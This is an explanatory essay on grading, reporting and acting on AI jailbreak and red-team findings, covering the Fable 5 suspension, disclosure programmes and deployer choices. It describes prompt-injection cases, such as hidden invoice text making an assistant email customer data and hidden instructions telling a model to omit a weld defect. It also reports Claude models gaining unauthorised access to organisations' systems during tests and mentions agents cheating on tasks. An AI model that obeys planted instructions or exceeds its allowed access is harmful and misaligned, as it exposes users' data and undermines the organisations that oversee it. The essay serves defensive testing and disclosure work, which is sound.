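CVSS has been a poor guide to which flaws to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research in which choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone did no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has replaced repair deadlines tied to CVSS with a decision process based on factors such as whether attackers are already using a flaw and whether they can automate the attack. Another system, EPSS, estimates the chance that somebody will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

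Jailbreaks have no equivalent of EPSS, and outsiders could not easily build one because developers hold most of the records that would show how often people use a given technique.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to vetted defenders. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its staff, outside companies and the American and British governments together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic presumably counted UK AISI's jailbreak as a narrower one.

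Amazon researchers then found prompts that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, and the government learned of their report. The Hacker News cites press reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The programmer Willison ran a script that kept calling the model until it stopped responding at 9:59 pm (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). CNAS says the directive was the government's first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.

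The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a fragile truce.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier trained on the behaviour in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic does not say how many more, so customers can't tell from the announcement how much the fix would disrupt their work.

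The parties agree on most of the dates but not on how serious the finding was or how Anthropic responded. Amazon's account comes mainly from newspapers and Anthropic.

| Claim | Where it comes from | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon got off-limits information that could aid cyberattacks | The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by The Hacker News | Anthropic agrees that the technique got past a safeguard, but calls the result routine defensive work |
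| Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak and put its product ahead of safety | David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council | CNAS says Anthropic did not immediately fix it; Anthropic says the government had given it only verbal evidence |
| A group linked to China had gained access | A Semafor report of the government's fears | None; it is unclear who the group was or how it got in |
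| Weaker models could do the same | Anthropic's own tests | None published by the government or Amazon |
| The new safeguards are extraordinarily strong | Anthropic, describing the view of CAISI, the US government's AI testers | The government lifted the controls, but that may have had other reasons |

On 12 June, Anthropic described a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On 30 June, it added that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit the flaw. The later account describes a more serious finding, because attackers have to turn a flaw into an exploit before they can use it. Anthropic may have seen more of the evidence by then.

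Anthropic's best evidence is the comparison with weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. One commentary, *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, argued that Amazon's example showed less familiarity with AI's cyber abilities than a large company's security team should have.

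This makes it likely that the particular answers in the report gave attackers very little help. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because known flaws are a poor test of whether Fable 5 could have found new ones the same way. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities, but a convincing test of that claim would have used unfamiliar code with harder flaws and compared Fable 5's results with those of the weaker models.

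The government's response also looks inconsistent with an earlier case. According to CNAS, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026, and no export controls followed. The best defence of treating the two cases differently is that the model behind Fable 5 is much better at cyberattacks, so a successful jailbreak could unlock more. That defence works only if the technique reaches those stronger abilities, which Anthropic denies.

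### Grading the Amazon finding

Neither side published a grade, so the ratings below are rough estimates based on the two scales. Because the government gave few details, its column shows what would probably have to be true for its response to make sense.

| Axis | On Anthropic's account | On the government's account |
|---|---|---|
| CJS: capability gain | Zero, since weaker models match it | High, if it finds flaws that other models miss |
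| CJS: breadth | Low, a few simple flaws in one body of code | Higher, if it works on other software |
| CJS: ease of weaponisation | Fairly high, since the request is simple | Fairly high |
| CJS: discoverability | High, since many people ask models to fix code | High |
| **CJS level** | **0** | **Well above 0** |
| CNAS: universality | A few prompts | Many prompts about cyberattacks |
| CNAS: depth | Not stated | At least a series of prompts |
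| CNAS: unlocks | Already available | Serious help that is otherwise out of reach |
| CNAS: diffusion | Easy to reproduce | Easy to reproduce, perhaps already in hostile hands |

Anthropic argued that the technique was harmless, describing the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. If so, almost anyone could find it by accident and use it, which raises two of the scores. The low grade therefore depends entirely on the capability gain being zero.

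That makes the draft very sensitive at the bottom of the scale. If a second grader gave the finding one point for capability gain, all the points for ease and discoverability would count, and the level could jump. Graders could easily disagree about that point, for example if weaker models found the same flaws but took much longer.

On the CNAS axes, most of the disagreement is about unlocks and a smaller part is about universality, so officials can at least see which questions to investigate first. CNAS proposes that the government reproduce a reported jailbreak, try variants and run it against other companies' models. Those tests would have resolved much of the disagreement on both axes.

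Semafor's report raises a problem that neither scale handles well. A jailbreak is more dangerous if a capable, hostile group is already using the model. Diffusion measures how many people can reproduce a technique, but one military hacking unit may matter more than a thousand curious customers. Information about who is using the model belongs in the threat model, and officials would have to factor it into either grade themselves.

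Anthropic has since changed which requests it permits. According to the system card for the later Fable 5.1, the model will allow vulnerability discovery in source code, as Anthropic's Opus 5 does, so much of what Amazon reported in June would probably not count as a bypass of Fable 5.1.

### Who decides the grade

A developer knows its model best and has the most to lose from a high grade. An AI Frontiers article co-written by FAR.AI's Adam Gleave reports that labs listen to outside testers but dispute the severity of their findings and set repair timelines alone. Labs sometimes also dispute whether there is a finding to grade. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak.

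CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency grade findings. They could test many companies' models and see secret intelligence about attackers, but the government is not neutral either. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses, and the company sued. If the government had issued an official grade in June, it would have been judging its own order.

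Resilient Cyber prefers a scale owned by an independent security body, such as OWASP, a non-profit foundation that already has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. That would probably be more credible than a scale owned by the companies it grades, though Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of the OWASP project, and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also have representatives there.

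Anthropic's draft has no procedure for settling disagreements. In a simple one, two graders would score each axis separately and publish both sets of scores with their evidence. If they ended up more than one level apart, they could run whichever test was most likely to settle the difference. Meanwhile, the developer could act on the higher grade where the remedy causes little disruption and is easy to undo, such as blocking the technique for a week, but should need better evidence to withdraw a model from hundreds of millions of people.

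### Biology, misbehaving agents and the insurer

The CJS scale would need considerable changes before it could grade biological misuse. Its highest score for capability gain requires help that is valuable to experts, but in biology, a model that lets a novice do what only experts could do before may be just as dangerous. The baseline also changes differently. Companies could patch Log4Shell within days of its disclosure, but there is no such quick fix for people's vulnerability to a disease.

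Developers have biological thresholds, but they use them to assess the model instead of the jailbreak. In Fable 5's system card, Anthropic treats the underlying model as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons. It judges that the model falls short of the threshold for novel ones, though with less confidence than for earlier models. A jailbreak can't unlock an ability the model lacks, so these assessments give graders an upper limit on how serious a jailbreak can be. Graders would still have to find out how much of the model's ability a particular jailbreak unlocks.

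Other public measures don't show how serious a finding is. The attack costs in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* and Gray Swan's attack success rates (6.2% per attempt against Gemini 4 Neon's biological safeguards) show how easily safeguards fail, but an easy jailbreak might yield only textbook material.

Jailbreak scales fit misbehaving agents even less well. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes Claude models that reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. No attacker had to discover a technique or turn it into a weapon, so two of the four CJS axes do not apply. A useful grade would depend on what the model could reach, how much damage it did, whether anyone could reverse that damage, and how long people took to notice.

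*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, calls for government hazard levels that would cover loss of control as well as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The levels would be modeled on nuclear hazard categories and laboratory biosafety levels. Like those, they would mainly determine how much protection a system needs, so someone would still have to grade individual incidents.

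The insurer can't use the CJS scale for either of its findings. Anthropic leaves fraud out of scope, and the doctored invoice makes the assistant act against a customer without revealing any forbidden knowledge. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak has very different consequences in a customer-service chatbot than in a model that controls a company's live systems. The insurer would do better to ask how many customers an attack could affect, what it would expose, whether staff would notice, and whether they could undo the damage. Leaked account details can't be taken back, so the insurer should fix the email leak before it works on the claims advice.

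## Reporting to deployers and acting on the report

Once testers have graded their findings, they have to explain them to people who did not watch the test. There seems to be no official standard for doing this after a short red-team exercise. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) announced draft US government guidance on automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that software can mark. A guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), also covers automated tests, but leaves out both red-teaming and the interpretation of results.

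Testers can still borrow from standards for similar work. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), one of the most detailed, sets out what developers should disclose about benchmark tests of chemical and biological knowledge. The standard grades only the reporting, so a company could score well for clearly describing a poor test.

### What belongs in the report

A report on a rapid test needs ten things, roughly in this order:

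1. The question, the decision that depends on it, and a short answer. McCaslin and colleagues also want evaluators to state which results would have changed their conclusion, and whether they wrote this down beforehand.
2. The version and settings: the model, its instructions, tools, filters and temperature. If customers will get a different version, the testers should describe the difference.
3. Dates, skilled hours, number of messages, and who paid. The Canadian government's advice, in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, is to disclose any relationship with the company under test.
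4. Access, from black-box to white-box, and which safeguards were on.
5. Attack classes tried and not tried. In OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, the advice is that "coverage gaps are findings".
6. Findings, each with its severity and reproduction rate, meaning how often the attack worked when the testers repeated it.
7. Null results, with the number of tries and the highest failure rate that would still fit them.
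8. Confidence in each conclusion, who judged the outputs, and any disagreement among the testers.
9. An expiry condition, such as a date or a change to the system.
10. Recommended follow-up, starting with whatever the deployer can do before the decision.

The red-teaming guide from Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, calls for the people affected to review the results before the testers finish the report. This helps catch mistakes, such as a filter that somebody switched off by accident. But the people who run the system shouldn't be able to remove a finding they dislike. If they dispute one, the testers can include both views in the report.

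The company also needs time to read the report. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to disclose how much time they had to interpret their results before deployment. If the insurer gets the report on Thursday evening and launches on Friday morning, the testing probably had little influence on the launch.

### A one-page example

In the insurer's first test, two testers spent three days on the chat assistant before launch. A report on that test would fit on a page. The details below are invented.

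| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Can a stranger with a web browser get customers' data or harmful advice from the assistant? The insurer will use the answer to decide whether to launch. |
| Short answer | Yes. A doctored document can make the assistant email out the details of the customer who uploads it. |
| System | Build 1.4, the planned launch version, with account lookup and email on. The testers could not see the system prompt or temperature. |
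| Dates and effort | 2 to 4 March; two testers, 48 hours in total; about 900 messages, all by hand. The insurer paid. |
| Access | Black-box, through a private copy of the website, with three test accounts |
| Safeguards | All on throughout. Nobody tested the assistant with them off. |
| Tried | Role-play, false authority, gradual escalation, instructions hidden in documents, requests for other customers' records |
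| Not tried | Images, automated attacks, staff logins, direct attacks on the account database |
| Finding 1: serious | Hidden text in an invoice made the assistant email account details to an outside address in 14 of 20 new conversations. The customer has to upload the invoice. Nobody can take back leaked details. |
| Finding 2: minor | A series of harmless-looking questions produced advice on padding a claim in 11 of 20 new conversations. A search engine finds similar advice. |
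| Null result | 60 varied attempts to read another customer's records all failed. If future attacks resembled these, up to about 5% could still succeed. |
| Confidence | High for finding 1, because the emails arrived. Low that other customers' records are safe from a skilled attacker. |
| Expires | On 4 June, or earlier if the model, instructions, filters or tools change |
| Follow-up | Launch with email off. Then spend at least a week, with grey-box access, on hidden instructions and other customers' records. |

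The page gives counts because "70%" would look more precise than it is. With 14 successes in 20 tries, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. The range is still wide with 100 questions. In ISED's example, a model that answers 83 of them correctly could plausibly have a true score anywhere from 74% to 89%.

The wording of the hidden instruction is deliberately left off the page. The insurer's engineers need it, but the board doesn't, and the page will probably reach more people than the testers expect. The working attack stays in the testers' restricted log.

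### Wording that the evidence supports

In its draft guidance on benchmarks, NIST advises evaluators to qualify their claims and not to apply results beyond their intended scope, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026). Red-team reports need the same care, since short phrases can easily overstate results.

| What happened | The testers can write | They can't write |
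|---|---|---|
| 60 failed attempts to read other customers' records | "We did not reach another customer's records in 60 attempts" | "Customer records are secure" |
| The invoice attack worked 14 times in 20 | "This invoice caused a leak in 14 of 20 conversations" | "The assistant leaks data 70% of the time" |
| The model refused 200 undisguised harmful requests | "The model refused all 200 direct requests" | "The model resists jailbreaks" |
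| A jailbreak worked on 18 of 30 requests in three categories | "It worked on 18 of 30 requests in three categories" | "We found a universal jailbreak", with no threshold |
| Nobody uploaded an image | "We did not test images" | "We found no problems with images" |

Testers should be equally specific about effort, so that readers can judge whether it was enough. "Extensive red-teaming" could describe almost anything. In a sample passage, McCaslin and colleagues give the number of techniques an imaginary company used to get around its safeguards, and add that its red team spent 240 person-hours over six weeks developing them.

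Suppose a newspaper gets hold of the insurer's page and prints the headline "AI assistant hands hackers customers' data". This overclaims because the assistant had not launched, so no real customer lost anything, and because the attack exposes only the person who uploads the doctored document. An accurate headline would be "Testers trick insurer's AI into leaking a customer's details before launch".

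The test had no pass mark, and the testers found a serious leak, so the headline "Our AI assistant passes independent security test" would be misleading, though the insurer's press office might prefer it. The company could truthfully say "Three-day test finds data leak in our AI assistant, so we are launching without email". If the press office finds that too alarming, it could leave the test out of its publicity.

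A pass mark would not have solved the problem. In an article on a later NIST draft, the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights warned compliance staff that "a passing score can create the wrong kind of confidence". The draft, announced in NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), describes how organisations can design tests around their own use of AI. The insurer would learn more from testing its own email tool than from a high score on somebody else's list of prompts.

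### Results with and without safeguards

Testers can run a model with its safeguards on to measure how often attackers get through, and with them off to measure what attackers would gain. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should report both results because either can mislead by itself. A model that refuses every dangerous request looks harmless until somebody publishes a jailbreak, and one that answers every such request may know nothing that would help an attacker.

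| Safeguards off | Safeguards on | What Bowen and colleagues conclude |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous abilities | Refuses reliably | Probably safe to release, even with open weights |
| No dangerous abilities | Often complies | Perhaps safe for now, but the developer needs better safeguards before it releases a more capable model |
| Dangerous abilities | Refuses reliably | Perhaps safe on the developer's own servers, with restrictions; unsafe with open weights |
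| Dangerous abilities | Often complies | The developer must strengthen the safeguards before any release |

Bowen and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models that are now old, o1 and GPT-4o. Both answered about 70% to 75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly, so a reader who saw only that result would have treated them alike. But GPT-4o complied with about half of 39 dangerous chemistry requests, while o1 complied with 10% to 15%. The team had no versions of the models without safeguards, so it estimated their abilities from questions that they almost never refused. Outside testers often have to use similar substitutes.

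One objection to testing both abilities and refusals is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety. If a model has no dangerous abilities, it hardly matters whether it refuses. Bowen and colleagues answer that refusal tests also show whether the safeguards are likely to work on the next, more capable model. That is a good reason for a developer to run both tests, but it matters less to a company that only wants to use the current model.

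Deployers want both results for a different reason, which is to learn what they are relying on. Suppose the padded-claim attack works 18 times in 20 with the insurer's filter off, and twice in 20 with it on. If the testers report only the second figure, managers may credit the model and later loosen the filter because it annoys customers. With both figures, they would know that the filter was stopping most of these attacks.

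The result without safeguards is also not always an upper limit. McCaslin and colleagues point out that o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests, which suggests that removing refusals can weaken a model in other ways. Testers should therefore describe how they or the developer removed the safeguards. If they could not get a version without safeguards, they should write "not tested" in that column rather than omit it.

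### Who hears what, and when

When testers find a jailbreak in a model that many companies use, they should normally tell the developer first, because the developer can change the model for everyone. They should then tell affected deployers, and tell the public after a fix. ISED also recommends giving different audiences different levels of detail, and the table adapts its advice.

| Audience | When | What they need | What to hold back |
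|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | At once, if the finding is serious | The full log, including the working attack, version and settings | Nothing relevant |
| Affected deployers | As soon as they can do something useful, often before the fix | The class of attack, affected versions, what the attacker must control, warning signs in logs, temporary protections | The working prompt and any dangerous output |
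| Government testers and other affected developers | With the developer, or soon after | Enough to reproduce the attack, over a secure channel | Details of unrelated products |
| Public | After the fix, or on a date agreed in advance | That the weakness existed, how serious it was, how much effort it took, what changed | Anything that would let a reader rebuild the attack |

Deployers are the hardest audience to inform well because a popular model may have thousands of them, and a secret shared with that many companies will probably leak. But deployers can often protect themselves without seeing the attack prompt. A warning such as "Text hidden in uploaded documents can trigger the email tool, so restrict who it can write to" would be enough for most engineers to act on.

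An embargo, the period of silence before publication, should have an end date. Otherwise, a developer could prolong it indefinitely by never fixing the weakness. If attackers are already using the weakness, deployers need to know immediately. For open-weight models, only a set date can end the embargo, because a fix doesn't reach copies people have already downloaded.

Some details should stay secret even after a fix, which makes public claims hard to check. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show the withheld details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the public report.

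The testers should report the doctored-invoice leak to the insurer first because the leak is in its product. The insurer should then tell the model's developer, since other companies' assistants may follow the same kind of hidden text. The testers' contract may forbid them from contacting the developer, so the insurer should settle before the test begins who will do so.

### Missing channels and broad confidentiality terms

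A tester who finds a jailbreak may not be able to find anyone to report it to. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, and FAR.AI's Adam Gleave wrote in AI Frontiers in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), and submit their work without seeing the grading criteria.

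Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they have. SpaceXAI directs jailbreak reports to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent the company a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

The NDAs restrict much more than sharing dangerous prompts. Anthropic's weapons programme forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its consent. OpenAI's terms cover "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". If a jailbreak also works on a competitor's model, the researcher may not be free to warn the competitor.

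Developers have some good reasons for secrecy. If a researcher publishes a working attack before the developer fixes the flaw, others can use it the same day. Developers may also fear lawsuits, which is a worse reason. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a risk could help someone prove negligence, which gives a developer a reason not to acknowledge reports.

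Google's stated reason is that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it relies on feedback buttons inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both may be right, since developers can often block a known technique quickly without fixing the underlying weakness. But even if a fix takes a long time, that doesn't justify refusing a detailed report. Google's buttons let people complain about a particular answer but not describe the method that produced it.

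Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open than the weapons programme. Anyone can submit a report without an NDA, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, though it doesn't pay for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the government suspended the model. That is plausible, but biological risks also call for more caution than software flaws do. That caution justifies keeping the prompts and outputs secret permanently, but it hardly justifies the same secrecy about the fact that a jailbreak existed.

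Both authors have an interest in this because they look for jailbreaks themselves, and FAR.AI also tests models for developers. Their proposals are still fairly moderate. They would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential and let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. NDAs would allow researchers to report to governments and other affected developers. Companies would publish their grading criteria and ideally let researchers appeal to an independent expert.

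### FLARE-AI and the idea of a clearing house

Ordinary software has a better system. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has taken reports of software flaws, told the affected companies and helped them agree on when to publish. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, argued that AI had no such structured process and needed its own. A later proposal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, lists three obstacles: no culture of reporting flaws, too few places to report them, and no legal protection for outside testers.

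FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool that university researchers released in July 2026, mainly addresses the second obstacle. To design it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems. The forms had 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Most had a field for the model's name but no separate field for its version or for how the reporter had accessed it, such as through a website or another company's product. Developers said they needed those details to fix anything. Only two systems included a question about whether the reporter had already made the problem public or was about to, which affects how urgent the report is.

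A person who uses FLARE-AI first says whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the tool directs them to the proper authorities, because even holding the evidence may be illegal. Everyone else fills in between six and 30 fields. The tool turns the answers into a standard file that other software can read, and the reporter chooses who should receive it. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate that telling a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026).

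At launch, the tool was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. CERT/CC is among the planned destinations. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC staff will review incoming reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with affected developers, vendors and integrators. They can also give a flaw a public identification number and publish a note about it. This could help deployers, because many already watch such notices for their other software.

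Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearing house that would grade every jailbreak on one scale, notify all affected developers at the same time, pay researchers from a common fund, and publish how long each company takes to fix problems. FLARE-AI doesn't grade flaws or pay anyone. Some developers may already share information privately, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have an agreement to do so through the Frontier Model Forum, but outsiders can't tell how much they use it.

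A clearing house would also attract thieves, because it would hold working attacks on flaws that developers had not yet fixed. FLARE-AI avoids part of this problem by not storing reports centrally, though recipients still have to store them. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

### How deployers use these reports

There seems to be almost no research on how deployers read red-team reports or what they do afterwards. NIST invited procurement specialists and business decision-makers to comment on its benchmark guidance but does not plan to publish the replies. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, but they list no insurer, bank or hospital. Their user studies covered people filing reports.

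Researchers could study this cheaply by giving managers at several companies one of two versions of the same report, then asking them what the test had ruled out and whether they would launch. Until someone does, advice about wording, including the table above, rests mostly on judgement.

### Does the finding reach the product?

A deployer that reads about a new jailbreak first has to work out whether the attack matters in its own product. People who handle ordinary software flaws face a similar problem. At a July 2026 forum on flaws that AI tools discover, which the CVE Program's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) records, participants said that priorities increasingly depend on how exploitable a flaw is, how exposed the system is, and the organisation's circumstances. For an AI product, this comes down to five questions:

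- Can an attacker control the input the attack needs? Customers in an ordinary chat window can't use response prefill, for example.
- What could the model do next? An assistant that only answers questions can do less damage than one that sends email.
- Which data can it reach in that conversation?
- Who uses it? Forty employees with named accounts are easier to watch than anonymous visitors.
- Would the deployer's filters see the attack? A filter that checks typed messages may never check the text of an uploaded invoice.

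If the attack might reach the product, the deployer should test it there. OWASP AI Exchange recommends using the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production. For the invoice, that includes uploading it through the normal page, since pasting its text into the chat would skip part of the attack's route.

OWASP AI Exchange also recommends testing the tools separately from the model. The insurer's engineers could bypass the model and send the email system a forged request to email a stranger. If the system sends the email, the only safeguard against a leak is the model's instructions, which a prompt injection can override. The search tool fails the test if it gives the model another customer's records, even if the model doesn't repeat them.

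### Choosing what to do

The deployer can limit features, add a check, delay the launch or accept the risk.

| Choice | When it makes sense | Example for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Limit features | One tool or data source causes most of the harm | Launch with email off |
| Add a check | Ordinary code can enforce a clear rule | Let the assistant email only the account holder |
| Delay | The harm is serious and neither of these would prevent it | Wait, if customers could read each other's records through account lookup |
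| Accept | The harm is small, easy to undo or available elsewhere | Leave the padded-claim advice for later |

Even a good check depends on the rest of the product. The rule about email recipients would fail if the insurer later let the assistant change the address on a customer's account, because an attacker could change the address first.

According to OWASP AI Exchange, a system fails the test if the harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is. Deployers should assume that attackers already know the technique. They can take alerts into account only if somebody would respond in time. If staff read an alert about a leaked account the next morning, it is too late to prevent the leak. OWASP AI Exchange also warns against dismissing a severe outcome just because it was rare in testing.

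If the insurer accepts a risk, a named manager should sign the decision and set a date to review it. The engineers should also save the attack, as OWASP AI Exchange suggests, so that they can rerun it if the company's circumstances or risk tolerance change.

A short conversation with the tester will often settle more than a second reading of the report. Useful questions include:

- Which version did you attack, and how does ours differ?
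- What does the attacker have to control?
- How many times did you try it, and how often did it work?
- Did a filter stop any of your attempts, and what got past it?
- Which of our tools would make this worse?
- What would the attack look like in our logs?
- What would you have tried with another two days?

The last question is probably the most useful to ask about a null result. The insurer should be less reassured if the tester immediately lists five promising ideas than if the tester struggles to think of one. Companies that have not yet hired a tester can find a guide to assessing red-teaming vendors listed on the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page.

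### An open-weight model with a known jailbreak

Suppose a 400-person engineering firm plans to run an open-weight model on its own servers to summarise inspection reports that its clients won't let it send to outside companies. A published test shows that one public prompt makes the model help with malware and weapons nearly every time. The developer can fix this only in a later version. The firm could retrain its own copy to refuse that prompt, but rewording the prompt might still work.

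This jailbreak matters less for the summaries than it seems to. An employee who wanted help with a weapon could download the same model at home, so rejecting the model would prevent almost nothing. If the model has no tools and employees log in under their own names, the firm could reasonably accept the jailbreak and keep the logs.

A bigger worry is that the inspection reports come from outside the firm, so a contractor could hide an instruction in one telling the model to leave a cracked weld out of the summary. The published jailbreak test doesn't measure this, so the firm has to test it itself. It could add hidden instructions to 300 varied reports with known defects and count the summaries that omit them. Even if none did, up to 1% of similar attacks could still succeed, which is too many where a missed crack could kill somebody. An engineer should therefore read the original report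 before approving a structure as safe.

The answer changes if the firm also wants to use the model in a public chatbot. It could filter the model's inputs and outputs. But even if the filters together stopped 95% of jailbreak attempts, someone who made 20 independent attempts would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). The information would be available elsewhere, but a screenshot of the chatbot giving it could damage the firm's reputation. A hosted model with stronger safeguards would probably be a better choice for the chatbot, since it doesn't need the confidential reports.

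Letting the model run code on the firm's network would be even more dangerous. A dishonest employee could use the jailbreak to make the assistant attack the firm's servers, which a copy of the model downloaded at home couldn't access. The firm should run such an assistant in an isolated environment with no access to live systems, or use another model.

Before choosing, the firm can look for public assessments. For example, NIST lists CAISI's completed assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. When reading an assessment of an open-weight model, the firm should rely most on the results without safeguards, because anyone with a copy of the weights can try to remove the safeguards.

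Test results can stay relevant for longer with an open-weight model, because the firm's downloaded copy stays the same until the firm replaces it, while a hosted model may change without much warning. But people will keep publishing new attacks that work on the downloaded copy. If the firm goes ahead with the summaries, it should name someone to watch for new attacks and rerun the tests when one appears.

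## Reviewing a system over weeks or months

Suppose the insurer's assistant has run without trouble for a year, and the company now wants it to approve and pay small claims without anyone checking them first. A fraud ring could spend months working out how the assistant decides, so another five-day test would reveal little about the attackers who matter most. The insurer hires four people to review the system for eight weeks.

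The weeks below are only a rough guess at how the team might divide its time, and the stages overlap.

| Stage | Weeks | What it can show that a few days cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Turn earlier findings into hypotheses | 1 | Whether separate findings have the same cause |
| Widen the threat model | 1 | Which attackers the earlier testers never imitated |
| Obtain grey-box or white-box access | 1–2 | Which safeguard stopped a failed attack, and what would happen without it |
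| Build tests for this system | 2–4 | Failures that occur only in the insurer's own claims process |
| Elicit the model's full ability | 3–5 | What a patient attacker with good tools and a large budget could get from it |
| Run long agent tasks and read the transcripts | 4–7 | Harm that builds up over many steps, and scores the model got by cheating |
| Examine the companies' own evidence and security | 2–7 | Whether monitoring, logins and repairs work as the companies believe |
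| Report | 8 | Whether the different kinds of evidence agree |

### From findings to hypotheses

In the earlier tests, a doctored invoice made the assistant email out a customer's details. A rapid test can stop there, but in a longer review the team needs to find out why it happened, because the cause may affect payments too. Perhaps the model follows anything in an uploaded file that looks like an instruction, so a doctored repair estimate might get a false claim approved. The main fault may instead have been that the email tool accepted any address, which the insurer has already fixed. The team can tell which by planting instructions unrelated to email and seeing whether the model follows them.

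The threat model also has to include more kinds of attacker. The first testers imitated a stranger with a web browser. Automatic payments might also attract a garage that submits hundreds of invoices a year, a dishonest claims handler with a staff login, or a ring that opens fifty policies and compares which claims the assistant pays. The ring is especially hard to imitate in a few days because it only needs to learn when the assistant stops asking for evidence, and none of the claims it submits to find out has to look like an attack.

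The insurer can hand over the system prompt, filter scores and payment code on the first day, but the model's weights belong to the developer. Most deployers' reviews will therefore be limited to grey-box access, unless the developer helps or the model has open weights. With grey-box access, the team can still tell whether the model refused a request or a filter blocked the message, and can switch off a filter in a test copy to see how much the system relied on it.

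### OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a longer, developer-run programme of this kind. Four private red-teaming organisations got access on 3 June 2026, and OpenAI published the card on 9 July. That is about 25 working days, slightly more than the 20 in the European code.

OpenAI chose organisations that it had worked with on earlier launches, so they already knew its policies and could build on their old attacks. They could probably achieve more in a month than newcomers could. OpenAI also gave them a private connection that behaved like the product but showed the labels that the filters assigned and the written reasoning of the AI monitor that reviews suspicious conversations. This information helped the testers find weak points quickly, but real attackers can't see it, so the time the testers took is a poor estimate of how long an attacker would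 need.

The testers mainly looked for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI first checked whether an attack produced prohibited output on several examples, with separate grading rules for cybersecurity and biology. Attacks that passed this quick screen went on to CyberGym and ExploitBench, benchmarks in which the model works as an agent on long hacking tasks.

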